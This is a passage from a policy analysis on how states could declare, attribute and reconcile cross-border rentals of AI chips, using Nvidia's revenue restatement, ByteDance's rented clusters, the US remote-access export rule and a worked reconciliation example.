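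Nvidia's published sales for a single year show the effect of switching between two of these rules. In its annual report for the year to January 2025, Nvidia listed revenue by customers' billing location. Singapore ranked second, with $23.7 billion, or 18% of the total, but shipments to Singapore were less than 2% of revenue. Nvidia explained in a footnote that customers use Singapore to centralise invoicing, while the products almost always go elsewhere.

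Singapore's government gave a similar account. Tan See Leng, the second minister for trade and industry, put physical deliveries to the country at less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue, as TrendForce reported in *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025). Both figures are only upper limits, and the minister may have relied on the company's data. Still, the seller and the receiving government agreed about where the goods were, which the billing figures do not show.

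In its report for the quarter ending October 2025, Nvidia began listing revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, which it considered a better representation of where its business comes from. *Segment Information*, a note in Nvidia's following annual report, restates the earlier year's revenue on the same basis.

| Revenue, year to January 2025 ($ billion) | By billing location | By customer headquarters |
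|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed separately |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 |
| Total | 130.5 | 130.5 |

The change raised China's figure by 46% and the US figure by 26%. Singapore was folded into "Other", which totaled $4.4 billion, so customers headquartered there accounted for less than a fifth of what Nvidia had billed to the country. The chips, the customers and the total did not change. If one government had used the old rule for compute and another the new one, an investigator could have spent months looking for smugglers to explain an $8 billion gap in China's figure.

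The new figures still don't show who uses the chips. Nvidia assigns revenue to the country where its direct customer has its headquarters, and many of those customers build servers for other companies. For the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers with headquarters in Taiwan was for end customers in the United States and Europe. A headquarters rule gives the wrong country if officials apply it to an intermediary.

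### One rental under every rule

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through the cloud company Aolani. Those chips would supply about 315 million chip-hours a year if they ran around the clock, before any conversion to H100s. The hardware would cost more than $2.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

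The arrangement was still a plan when the Journal described it, and ByteDance may not have received the whole cluster since. Aolani was operating about $100 million worth of hardware at the time. In September Aolani (2026) announced that another 22,000 chips in Malaysia and the Philippines would bring its total to more than 48,000. Without them, it would have about 26,000, too few for ByteDance's cluster unless the two projects overlap. Aolani may now also need a US licence to continue. The 36,000 figure is therefore best read as the size of the deal rather than a count of working chips.

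Aolani would own and operate the cluster, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*, though it was not completely clear who was paying for it. Aolani says its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them. Its investors include a venture-capital firm in Singapore, and its holding company is in the Cayman Islands. Aolani was founded in Singapore, according to Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026). ByteDance intends to use the chips for research outside China and to meet demand from customers around the world, and has AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle.

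| Rule | State for this rental | What the answer rests on |
|---|---|---|
| *Host state* | | |
| Location of the chips | Malaysia | Press reports of the deal |
| Provider's residence | Malaysia, Singapore or the Cayman Islands | Which Aolani company counts as the provider |
| Place of invoice | Unclear | The contract, which isn't public |
| *Renter state* | | |
| Contracting customer's residence | Perhaps Singapore | ByteDance's use of a Singapore subsidiary in Norway |
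| Headquarters of ultimate parent | China | ByteDance's ownership |
| User's location | Singapore and the United States, perhaps others | Where ByteDance has AI teams |

Combining the provider's residence with the contracting customer's gives the strangest result. If both companies are residents of Singapore, the rental counts as domestic, so neither Malaysia nor China would declare anything and all 315 million chip-hours would stay in Malaysia's total. An agreement that limited China's compute would not count the cluster toward that limit, even though one of China's largest AI developers was using it.

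Defining the host as the state where the chips are located removes that problem but leaves three possible renters. The compute belongs to China by ownership and probably to Singapore by contract. If it were assigned by the location of the engineers, part of it would count toward the total of the United States. American negotiators would presumably not accept that, because their government has been trying to keep such chips away from Chinese companies.

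### The pair most likely to produce agreement

Two governments would probably agree most often if they defined the host as the state where the chips are located and the renter as the state where the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered, because neither depends on which contract an official is reading. For example, officials in Norway may have Nscale's contract with Spring, while officials in Beijing may have an internal invoice that Spring sent to another ByteDance company. Under the contracting-customer rule, the contract suggests a rental to Singapore, while the invoice suggests a rental from Singapore. Under the parent rule, both groups of officials should trace the customer to ByteDance and identify China as the renter.

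The pair also gives a clear answer for other rentals in the news. INF Tech has its headquarters in Shanghai, and its chips are in Indonesia. Tencent plans to lease about 6,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips at an Indonesian site run by Nscale, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026). In both cases, Indonesia would be the host state and China the renter state. The United Kingdom, where Nscale is based, would have no role. These cases are easier than average, though, because journalists write about rentals whose customers have well-known Chinese parents. An obscure start-up with investors in four countries would be harder to classify.

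For a single direct contract, the contracting-customer rule might well produce agreement more often, since the provider and the customer both see the same name on the contract. But the customer chooses that name, as with the Singapore subsidiary that signed for a Chinese developer in Malaysia. A group like ByteDance would find it far harder to move its headquarters than to register another subsidiary. The new US licensing rule likewise reaches ByteDance through its Singapore subsidiary, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*.

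Declarations should still record the provider, the billing entity and the contracting customer, even though those details would not affect the national totals. An investigator who found China missing from one declaration and Singapore missing from the other could then see that the two governments had used different rules. The IMF similarly advises statistical offices to publish which method they used.

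### Declaring a chain of resales

A reseller adds another contract between the provider and the user. Suppose a provider in Malaysia rents 100 million chip-hours to a reseller headquartered in Singapore. The reseller rents 60 million to a Chinese company and 30 million to a Japanese one, and fails to sell the other 10 million. Governments could declare each contract separately, or they could declare only the country that hosts the chips and the country of whichever company ends up with the chip-hours.

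| Rental (million chip-hours) | Each contract separately | Looking through the reseller |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia to Singapore | 100 | 10 |
| Singapore to China | 60 | 0 |
| Singapore to Japan | 30 | 0 |
| Malaysia to China | 0 | 60 |
| Malaysia to Japan | 0 | 30 |
| Total declared | 190 | 100 |

If everybody reports correctly, both methods give the same net national totals, with Malaysia losing 100 million chip-hours and China, Japan and Singapore gaining 60, 30 and 10 million. But declaring each contract counts most of the chip-hours twice in the gross figures and makes Singapore appear to supply 90 million that came from chips in Malaysia. Looking through the reseller ties every rental to a building that an inspector could visit, and it is the only method consistent with defining the host by the location of the chips. The unsold time goes to Singapore because only the reseller had those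 chips available.

Malaysia can't make such a declaration from its provider's records alone, since the provider knows only the reseller. The reseller would have to report its customers, but it would be reluctant to give that list to a provider that could sell to them directly. It could instead give the list to the governments or to the agreement's secretariat, with a contract number that links each resale to the original rental. The chain would end with the last company that decides what runs on the chips. If ByteDance uses Aolani's chips to run its own apps, the chain ends with ByteDance. If ByteDance rents some of them to another company, that company becomes the renter for those hours.

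Some contracts leave the user undecided for years. Nvidia has promised to rent computing from certain AI cloud companies, usually for six years, under agreements worth $36 billion in July 2026. The cloud companies can stop supplying Nvidia whenever another customer offers better terms. An official who relied on the original contracts would assign all of this compute to the United States until about 2032, regardless of who was using it. Declarations should therefore assign chip-hours to the customer that had them in the reporting period, even if someone else had guaranteed to pay for them.

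### Objections to the parent rule

The parent rule may overstate how much compute a country's government can direct. ByteDance engineers in San Jose work under American law, and the Malaysian cluster is reportedly for research outside China and for serving customers worldwide. Counting all 315 million chip-hours as Chinese assumes that ownership brings control, which may be true of some corporate groups but not others.

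Officials may also struggle to identify the parent. Aolani itself would be a difficult case if it were a customer, because its founders are in Singapore, its holding company is in the Cayman Islands and its main sites are in Malaysia. A joint venture with two equal owners has no single parent. The agreement would need a fallback for such companies, perhaps the country where most of their senior managers work, but two governments could disagree about each fallback too.

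National statistics would be of limited help, because they treat a subsidiary as a resident of its own country, not its parent's. Similarly, the IMF guidance says that recording a provider's headquarters as the trading partner has some appeal, because the headquarters usually bears the contract's risks, but that doing so departs from the residence principle. Governments that adopted the parent rule would have to collect new data rather than reuse their services surveys.

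The most serious objection is that a company can change which country its chips count towards by buying them instead of renting them. If ByteDance rents 36,000 chips from Aolani, the chips count towards China's total. If a Malaysian subsidiary of ByteDance buys the same chips and uses them for the same work, they count towards Malaysia's total because there is no rental. A corporate group whose home country is near its limit would therefore have a reason to buy chips through a foreign subsidiary.

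Negotiators could close this gap by treating a corporate group's use of its own chips abroad as a rental to the parent company's country. But the chips that American companies run for themselves in foreign data centres would then move into the US total, so the US government might prefer to keep the gap.

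## What each state records, and where the figures come from

Once Norway and China agree that Norway is the host of ByteDance's rented chips and China is the renter, officials in both countries still have to choose which amount to record. The contract with Nscale presumably gives a number of chips and a price, Nscale's systems show when ByteDance had the chips, and ByteDance's engineers know how much work the chips did. If two honest governments choose different measures, their figures could be as far apart as if one of them had lied.

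### Which quantity to declare

Money is a poor measure of computing, although statisticians already collect figures on it and both parties to a contract know what one paid the other. According to the IMF's draft guidance on cloud computing, providers typically charge by the hour, at rates that vary with the time of use, the location of the server and the memory used. Customers who buy in advance may get a discount. Tax planning distorts the figures further, because multinational companies can choose where they hold intellectual property and what their subsidiaries charge each other. Ireland and the Netherlands account for 2% of OECD countries' GDP, but they supplied 53% of those countries' exports of computer services in 2016.

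A physical quantity avoids these problems, though the two sides can't see every physical quantity equally well.

| Quantity | Can the provider see it? | Can the customer see it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money paid | Yes | Yes | Prices vary between customers and over time |
| Chips reserved | Yes | Yes | Ignores how long the rental lasts |
| Chip-hours reserved | Yes | Yes | Includes idle chips |
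| Chip-hours run | Sometimes | Yes | Some providers don't monitor what the chips are doing |
| Operations performed | Rarely | Yes, as an estimate | Requires knowledge of the customer's work |

The number of operations performed would be the most informative figure to record, since researchers usually describe the size of a training run that way. A developer can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A provider that rents out bare servers would have to monitor the customer's work to get the same figure, and few customers would allow that. Only the developer could then declare the figure, so there would be no second record to compare it with.

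Chip-hours reserved are probably the best compromise. They count the hours the customer had the chips, whether or not it ran anything on them. Suppose a company reserves 1,000 chips for a 30-day month and leaves them idle 40% of the time. It has reserved 720,000 chip-hours and used 432,000. If the host state declared the hours reserved and the renter state declared the hours used, their figures would differ by 288,000 chip-hours even though both were accurate.

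For an agreement about what a country could develop, the capacity its companies had available is arguably the right thing to count, even though including idle chips overstates what the renter state has done with its compute. The simplest rule for outages is to deduct only the hours for which the provider has credited the customer, because both companies then have a copy of the credit note.

### Converting one chip into another

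Total processing performance (TPP), the US export-control measure of a chip's speed, already provides a way to convert counts of one chip model into another. It is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's published speed for an H100 is about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of 15,832. For a B200 it is about 4,500 trillion, which gives 36,000. One B200 therefore counts as about 2.27 H100s.

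> H100 chip-hours = chips × hours × (TPP of the chip ÷ 15,832)

The conversion more than doubles the size of the rentals that journalists have reported. These figures assume that the customer has every chip around the clock for a year.

| Rental | B200 chips | Million chip-hours | Million H100 chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance in Norway | 2,304 | 20 | 46 |
| Tencent in Japan | 15,000 | 131 | 299 |
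| ByteDance in Malaysia, as planned | 36,000 | 315 | 717 |

TPP measures only peak arithmetic speed, so it can undervalue a chip with fast memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for sale in China, counts as about 0.15 of an H100 by TPP. But it can read its memory slightly faster than an H100 can, and memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can run a trained model. TPP would therefore understate the compute of a country that rented H20s to run chatbots.

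Both governments would have to convert chip-hours at the same rate, and the safest way to ensure that is to leave the conversion to the agreement's secretariat. Each government could declare the chip model and the unconverted chip-hours, and the secretariat could apply a single table to both declarations. If the secretariat later raised the H20's rate, it could recalculate old totals without asking anyone to file again.

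### The period and the threshold

Developers can finish a large training run within a few months, so an annual declaration might arrive long after the run had ended. Monthly declarations would arrive sooner but take more work. A quarterly declaration with a separate figure for each month seems a reasonable compromise, and the monthly figures would help show whether hours missing from March were recorded in April.

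Both governments should assign chip-hours to the month in which the customer had the chips, regardless of the invoice date. If a company prepays in January for 1,000 chips for the whole year, the correct entry for January is 744,000 chip-hours, but an official working from the payment might enter the full year's 8.76 million. The agreement should also fix the time zone in which a quarter ends. The one-hour difference between Jakarta and Beijing affects less than 0.05% of a quarter, but using Coordinated Universal Time would remove it with no extra work.

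A reporting threshold would spare small customers the paperwork. Negotiators could borrow one from the new US rule on remote access. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts that rule's threshold at 12,000,000 TPP in aggregate. At 15,832 TPP per chip, this is roughly 760 H100s, which could supply about 6.6 million chip-hours in a year or 1.7 million in a quarter.

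The US threshold applies to capacity, and expressing it in chip-hours would change which companies it covers. A company that rented 9,000 H100s for a week would have about 1.5 million chip-hours. That is below a quarterly threshold of 1.7 million, even though the company had nearly 12 times the capacity at which the US rule applies. A threshold on the largest number of chips held at once would cover this company, but it would also cover one that rented 800 chips for an afternoon, so the agreement might add a small minimum number of chip-hours.

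Whatever its level, the threshold should apply to the total rented by all companies with the same ultimate parent, so that a group can't avoid it by splitting a contract among subsidiaries. If a group rents 500 H100s from each of two Malaysian providers, each provider would see only a rental below the threshold, and only the Malaysian government could see the total of 1,000. Providers would have to report smaller rentals to their own government, perhaps from a tenth of the threshold, and officials would have the extra work of adding them together.

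A group could still rent 500 H100s in each of four countries. No host state would have to declare anything, and only the renter state could find all 2,000. The renter state could declare these rentals anyway and mark them as below the host's threshold, so that nobody mistakes the unmatched entries for discrepancies.

### A minimal form

Most of the fields on the form would serve to identify the rental rather than measure it.

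| Field | Host state's likely source | Renter state's likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Host state and data centre | Provider's site records | Contract or the provider's online console |
| Provider, billing entity and contracting customer | Contract and invoices | Contract and invoices |
| Customer's ultimate parent and its headquarters | Provider's checks on the customer | Company register and group accounts |
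| Type of service (bare chips or a managed service) | Contract | Contract |
| Chip model | Provider's inventory | Contract or the customer's technical records |
| Chip-hours reserved in each month | Provider's meters or allocation records | Customer's scheduling logs |
| Largest number of chips held at once | Provider's allocation records | Customer's scheduling logs |
| Contract number and, for a resale, the original contract's number | Provider or reseller | Customer |
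| Basis of the figure (meter, contract, survey or estimate) | Officials who compile the declaration | Officials who compile the declaration |

The form has no field for the price, which companies would least like to disclose and which the national totals don't require. Companies may also object to sharing the names, and governments could exchange codes instead. Whoever compares the declarations can use the last field to judge how reliable each figure is. A 10% gap between a host's metered figure and a renter's estimate might not mean much, but the same gap between two sets of machine logs would need explaining.

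### What the host state can find out

Providers are the obvious source for the host's declaration because they need most of the information to run their businesses. A provider that charges by the hour must record the hours each customer uses. One that leases a whole cluster for a fixed fee may not meter usage for billing, but it knows how many chips it handed over, when it did so, and when any of them failed.

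The operator of a colocation site can name the company that owns the servers but may not know which company is using them. A host government would therefore need to require reports from whoever sells the computing time, including resellers.

Providers have less reason to know who ultimately owns a customer that pays its bills, but export controls are beginning to give them a reason. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, eased its policy on selling certain chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions include the buyer's procedures for identifying its customers and preventing unauthorised remote access.

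Those procedures would produce useful records if China were the host state, but they may be less reliable than they look. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that shell companies can conceal who really benefits, and that checking how buyers inside China use the chips is structurally very difficult.

### The US rule on remote access

BIS's rule of November 2026 requires data centres outside the United States to find out who owns their customers. Until then, the US government had little systematic information about rentals at these data centres. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that in August BIS enforcement staff began compiling a list of countries where Chinese companies were using chips remotely.

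Such rentals were generally legal. BIS advised in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley gives this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) and concludes that the new rule narrows the earlier position but does not entirely overturn it.

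The Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on 19 November as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It applies the restriction to the chips. Companies need a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if they have "knowledge" that a data centre will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to a covered customer. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. The requirement applies wherever the data centre is and covers indirect access, so using a reseller would not remove it.

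A customer is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in a country on D:5, the US list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, and the United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for this purpose. The test is close to the parent rule for identifying the renter state, so a provider complying with US law would already be collecting the hardest field on the form.

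The 12,000,000 TPP threshold applies to a single data centre or to a set of linked ones. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres are linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. All three rentals in the conversion table would exceed the threshold. ByteDance's in Norway would be about 7 times the threshold, Tencent's in Japan 45 times and the planned cluster in Malaysia 108 times. But a group that rented 500 H100s in each of three unlinked data centres would stay below the threshold at every site, while a declaration based on the group's total would include all 1,500.

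The rule can also cover chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts supplying a covered customer above the threshold after the original export, whoever makes the transfer, such as its owner or operator, needs a licence. Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain one if they want to continue. Those that don't may "face future export restrictions". BIS will consider applications case by case.

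The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media, because BIS does not think they pose the same threat. This exemption could leave a large amount of compute uncounted. ByteDance's apps depend on recommending videos, and the company could presumably switch the chips it uses for this to other work at short notice. A host state that relied on providers' licence records might omit these rentals, while a Chinese survey of ByteDance would include them.

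Data centres and chip exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for any direct or indirect ownership or control by people or companies in the listed countries. The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if certain reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, says these reports are monthly.

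Those monthly reports are a condition for shipping chips. They could help an inspector estimate how many chips a host state has, but they do not record who rents them.

The rule licenses access but does not create paired declarations by host and renter. If Aolani wanted a licence to serve ByteDance in Malaysia, it would apply to the US government, which is neither host nor renter but might then know more about the rental than Malaysia or China did. Malaysia could pass its own law requiring Aolani to file the same facts in Kuala Lumpur, but the rule's main provisions don't require Malaysia to do so, or China to supply a matching figure.

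It is also too early to know how well the checks will work. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expect the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be important subjects. They also call some of the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable. Before BIS issued the rule, Stanciuc reported doubts about whether the agency's powers, built around the movement of goods, covered cloud contracts. A host state that based its declarations on US compliance records would lose that source if a court struck the rule down or a later administration withdrew it.

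### What the renter state can find out

The rented data centres are abroad, so the renter state has to find the customers and survey them. The IMF's guidance includes a sample questionnaire for companies that may buy cloud services. Its questions cover which providers a company uses, which countries those providers are in and how much the company spends with foreign providers each year. They also cover whether the company knows where the data centres are, and whether the billing address is somewhere else. Officials could adapt the questionnaire for compute, but they would have to add questions on chips and hours.

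National statistical offices are still at an early stage with even the simpler questions. In Eurostat's September 2025 survey, the member states that had some information got it mostly by surveying companies, and made only limited use of business registers, tax records and payment data. Many identified the country a service came from using tax registrations or the company's own answer, but a tax registration in Ireland would not show that the chips were in Norway.

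The same offices had trouble separating one type of cloud service from another, or short contracts from long ones. A compute declaration depends on the first distinction because it covers rented chips but not finished software. The second would help identify the long leases of dedicated clusters that matter most. Eurostat suggests that countries may need to exchange data with each other, and most of them expect their methods to improve. The progress of the member states that didn't answer is unknown.

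The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has asked multinational companies about cloud computing several times. In its 2019 and 2024 surveys of US investment abroad, it asked American parent companies and their foreign affiliates for their cloud sales, the associated costs and the number of employees involved. Some companies misread the question and many others did not answer it, even though BEA staff contacted companies before and during the survey.

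BEA's other sources have been little better. Its first estimates of US cloud output were too high because they used census categories that included unrelated internet and data products. In 2022 it switched to revenue figures from IDC, a market-research company. Its trade surveys still combine cloud computing and data storage in one category, which grew from 1% of US imports of computer services in 2006 to 22% in 2024. BEA is an experienced office in a country with many cloud providers, and it still has trouble counting sales, so a renter state should expect more trouble counting purchases.

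Other records can fill some of the gaps:

- Bank reports can show that a company paid for computing abroad, though often they name only the billing entity.
- Tax returns may show that a company deducted the cost of renting computers, though probably not which chips it rented or where.
- Procurement files should be accurate for the government's own rentals, but a defence ministry may refuse to release them.
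- Data-protection law can require companies to know where their data are, as Brazil's does for personal data.

These sources would be more useful for finding companies that should have answered the survey but didn't, since none is likely to contain a figure in chip-hours.

### Why the renter's record is likely to be weaker

Buyers of computing, like buyers of other services, are harder to survey than sellers, and missing responses can noticeably lower the total a renter state declares. In a hypothetical example, ten providers in a host state rent out 100 million chip-hours to 200 customers from one renter state. The five largest customers rent 80 million of those hours, and the other 195 rent the remaining 20 million. All ten providers respond to the host state's survey, so it declares the full 100 million. The renter state gets responses from the five largest customers and from smaller ones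 that account for half of the remaining hours, so it declares 90 million. The 10% gap is due entirely to customers who didn't respond.

The parent rule also makes the renter's job harder. ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary could sign a contract in Norway and pay for it from a Singapore bank account, and the rental might then appear in neither a Chinese survey of resident companies nor a Chinese record of bank payments. China would have to make ByteDance's parent company report rentals by every subsidiary worldwide. BEA's surveys are a partial precedent, since they cover parents and their foreign affiliates together, but the low response rate is not encouraging.

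The difference may well be smaller for AI chips than for cloud services in general. A reporting threshold would remove most of the small customers in the example. A company that leases thousands of chips also knows how many it has, because its engineers have to make them work together. A government that wanted the figures from its largest AI developers might need to question only a few dozen companies. If the renter's record for these customers were weak, it would be more because the government lacked the power or the will to ask than because the customers didn't know the answer.

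What a state records also depends on what companies must already report at home. China is the renter in most of the cases that journalists have described, so negotiators should establish early whether Chinese law requires companies to tell any ministry about computing they rent abroad. If it does, Beijing could have better records than the experience of European and American statisticians suggests.

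Governments could check the provider's figures by asking customers to report chip-hours from their own scheduling logs. Having each provider send its customer a quarterly statement to pass on to the customer's government would improve the renter's figures quickly, but it would be a weaker check. The two declarations would agree much more often, but only because both came from the provider.

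## Matching the declarations: a worked example

Once both governments have filed their forms, the agreement's secretariat would presumably compare them. An invented example with three states shows how that could work. State H hosts 100,000 H100s, which can supply at most 876 million chip-hours a year. Companies that belong to state R rent some of them. State T has no AI chips and no companies that use them, but a reseller sends its invoices from an office there.

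All figures are in millions of H100 chip-hours and cover the agreement's first year. H declares that it rented out 300 to R and 60 to T. R declares that it rented 270 from H and 55 from T. T declares nothing. Under the rules on hosts and parent companies, neither H nor R should have named T, but officials in both copied the reseller's address from its invoices.

Before comparing numbers, the secretariat would check that both governments covered the same months, applied the same threshold and counted the same kinds of service. The central banks of Austria, Italy and Spain began in a similar way when they compared their balance-of-payments records in 2022 and 2023, in a project coordinated by the European Central Bank (ECB). Accoto, Aruqaj and colleagues, in *Improving the quality of balance of payments statistics via granular bilateral analysis*, describe how they first laid out each country's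 definitions, data sources and estimation methods in a common table. The secretariat could predict some of the gaps between the two declarations from such a table alone.

### One row for each pair of states

The secretariat then gives every pair of states a row, with a separate row for each direction if they rent to each other. It calculates two measures:

> discrepancy = host state's figure − renter state's figure
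>
> relative discrepancy = discrepancy ÷ host state's figure

| Rental | Host's figure | Renter's figure | Discrepancy | Relative discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H to R | 300 | 270 | +30 | 10.0% |
| H to T | 60 | Nothing declared | +60 | 100% |
| T to R | Nothing declared | 55 | −55 | Undefined |
| All rows | 360 | 325 | +35 | 9.7% |

A positive discrepancy means the host declared more than the renter. T appears as a host only because R named it as one. UNSD calls the difference at this stage, before any correction, the "published asymmetry", and calls what is left at the end the "remaining asymmetry".

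The total of +35 is misleadingly small, because the −55 in one row cancels most of the +60 in another. Adding up the discrepancies without their signs gives a gross discrepancy of 145:

> gross discrepancy = 30 + 60 + 55 = 145

Real trade data show the same effect. *EU Asymmetries 2017 19*, from the British tax and customs authority HMRC, gives a net discrepancy of −€3.8 billion for the UK's goods trade with the EU in 2018, but an absolute discrepancy of €14 billion. *Bilateral Trade Asymmetries Between Nepal and India* (Pudasaini, 2025) found that the two countries' records over eight years differed by only 4.2% for Nepal's imports and 0.9% for its exports, but the import discrepancy was +61% for one group of clothing and −36% for cotton. The 0.9% export figure also averages out large changes over time, from above 7% in 2023 to below zero in 2024.

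Percentages have a different weakness, since they depend on which figure is the denominator. Pudasaini divides by the importer's figure, which corresponds to the renter's. Eurostat's *ESS Quality and performance Indicators 2014* divides by the average of the two. In the example, this choice changes the percentage little when both states have declared something, but a great deal when one hasn't.

| Rental | Divided by host's figure | Divided by average | Divided by renter's figure |
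|---|---|---|---|
| H to R | 10.0% | 10.5% | 11.1% |
| H to T | 100% | 200% | Undefined |
| T to R | Undefined | −200% | −100% |

The calculations below use the host's figure because it is easier to interpret once every rental has a real host and probably rests on better records. The average of the two figures has the advantage of giving an answer unless both are zero.

A percentage also doesn't show the size of the flow. Nepal's exports of prepared fruit and vegetables to India have a discrepancy of −72,368% in Pudasaini's data, and Pudasaini warns that small denominators inflate some of the extreme values. Accoto and colleagues note that ranking discrepancies by absolute size tends to put the largest flows first, even if their two records are proportionally close. A secretariat would therefore want to rank discrepancies by both percentage and absolute size.

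They also describe an indicator of how much each country contributes to the disagreement within a group. Applied to compute, it would be:

> a state's share = gross discrepancy in the rows that name it ÷ gross discrepancy in all rows

T's share is 115 ÷ 145, or 79%, against 62% for H and 59% for R. (The shares add up to 200% because each row names two states.) A country with no AI chips is therefore involved in most of the disagreement, which strongly suggests that the other two have recorded it incorrectly. T was right to declare nothing, but the indicator can't show who made the mistake.

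### Rentals with no partner

In the table, H declares 60 rented to T and R declares 55 rented from T, but T reports neither. The two discrepancies have opposite signs and similar sizes, and both involve T, so the secretariat should suspect that one rental passed through T on paper.

The forms can confirm this. H's entry names the reseller as the contracting customer, R's entry names it as the supplier, and the contract number on the resale leads back to the original rental in H. The secretariat therefore moves both entries to the row for H and R. H's figure rises from 300 to 360 and R's from 270 to 325. The discrepancy is now 35, or 9.7% of H's figure.

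The correction has increased the discrepancy between H and R from 30 to 35, since the reseller's rentals contained another 5 of disagreement that the table had shown under T. The total for all rows is still +35, because moving entries between rows can't change it. But the gross discrepancy has fallen from 145 to 35. If it had risen, the secretariat should have doubted the correction. Similarly, the wider gap for video game consoles in the Canadian data suggests that third countries were not the main problem there.

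The contract numbers are better evidence for the correction than a fall in the gross discrepancy, which could also come from two unrelated errors cancelling. The correction still assumes that R's companies used all 60 of the reseller's chip-hours. If the reseller left 5 unsold, or sold them to a customer from a fourth state, H should have declared only 355 to R. The reseller's customer list would settle that.

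### Hours in the wrong year

Some of R's companies recorded their December rentals when the invoices arrived in January. This shows in the monthly figures, where R's total is unusually low in December and unusually high in January. The invoices show that 15 of January's chip-hours belong to December, so the secretariat adds 15 to R's figure for the year.

| Stage | H's figure | R's figure | Discrepancy | Relative discrepancy |
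|---|---|---|---|---|
| As declared, H to R only | 300 | 270 | 30 | 10.0% |
| After moving the reseller's rentals | 360 | 325 | 35 | 9.7% |
| After correcting for late invoices | 360 | 340 | 20 | 5.6% |

The remaining 20 million chip-hours equal about 2,280 H100s running all year. That is less than half of ByteDance's rental in Norway, converted to H100s. Whether an agreement should accept a gap of that size depends on its tolerance.

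In the second year the secretariat would have to subtract these 15 from R's figure and add any new late invoices at the end of that year. Without the subtraction, it would count the same hours in both years. Countries with different accounting years need a larger adjustment of the same kind. Pudasaini had to convert Nepal's figures from a year that starts in mid-July to India's, which starts in April. A secretariat could do this for compute only if it had monthly data.

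Comparing whole years avoids much of the work of matching declarations. Accoto and colleagues summed quarterly figures into annual ones so that mismatches between quarters would mostly disappear, and looked at three years together to separate lasting differences from single events. The parties to an AI agreement may not be able to wait that long, because a training run can be short.

### What happens to the national totals

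The discrepancy matters because renter attribution carries it into each state's total. Suppose R hosts no chips of its own.

| | H's total | R's total | T's total | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H subtracts its rentals, R's figure as declared | 516 | 325 | 0 | 841 |
| H subtracts its rentals, R's figure after the timing correction | 516 | 340 | 0 | 856 |
| H does not subtract its rentals, R's figure as declared | 876 | 325 | 0 | 1,201 |

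Only 876 million chip-hours physically exist. In the first row, 35 million of them are in nobody's total, and the timing correction reduces that to 20 million. In the last row, the sum is 325 million too high because H and R both count the chips that R declared.

H could declare the same rentals in all three rows. It might report 360 rented out but not subtract them from its national total, by mistake or on purpose. Comparing H's declaration with R's would still give a discrepancy of 35 and would miss the much larger double count. So the secretariat also needs each state's calculation of its total, and should check the sum of all the totals against the number of chips. That check can detect an error in the world total but can't identify which pair of states caused it, and it works only if every state with a relevant share of the chips takes part.

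### The pattern each error leaves

Most errors leave a recognisable pattern if the secretariat has several rows and several periods to compare.

| Error | Typical pattern | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Double counting | The renter declares hours that the host omits, or the host declares them but doesn't subtract them. National totals add up to more than the chips could supply. | The totals sum to 1,201 instead of 876 |
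| Omission by the renter | The host's figure is higher, or has no counterpart. National totals add up to too little. | 20 missing after all corrections |
| Wrong partner | Two discrepancies of similar size and opposite sign appear in rows that share a state. | +60 for H to T, −55 for T to R |
| Wrong unit | The ratio between the two figures is the same for every rental of one chip model, or for every rental a state declares. | None |
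| Wrong period | A discrepancy in one period reverses in the next. | 15 missing in December and extra in January |

A wrong unit is often the easiest to recognise, because the ratio suggests the cause. If R entered a cluster of B200s as H100s, a rental of 100 million H100 chip-hours would appear as 44 million, and the ratio of 2.27 would match the conversion table. A ratio of 1,000 would suggest that someone had entered a figure in thousands in a column meant for millions.

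The pattern for a wrong partner can also appear between categories. The discrepancies between Italy's and Spain's records of cross-border loans partly cancelled out those in deposits. Accoto and colleagues traced this to Italy classifying as deposits some items that the international manuals treat as loans. A compute secretariat might see the same pattern if one government listed a contract under bare chips and the other under managed services.

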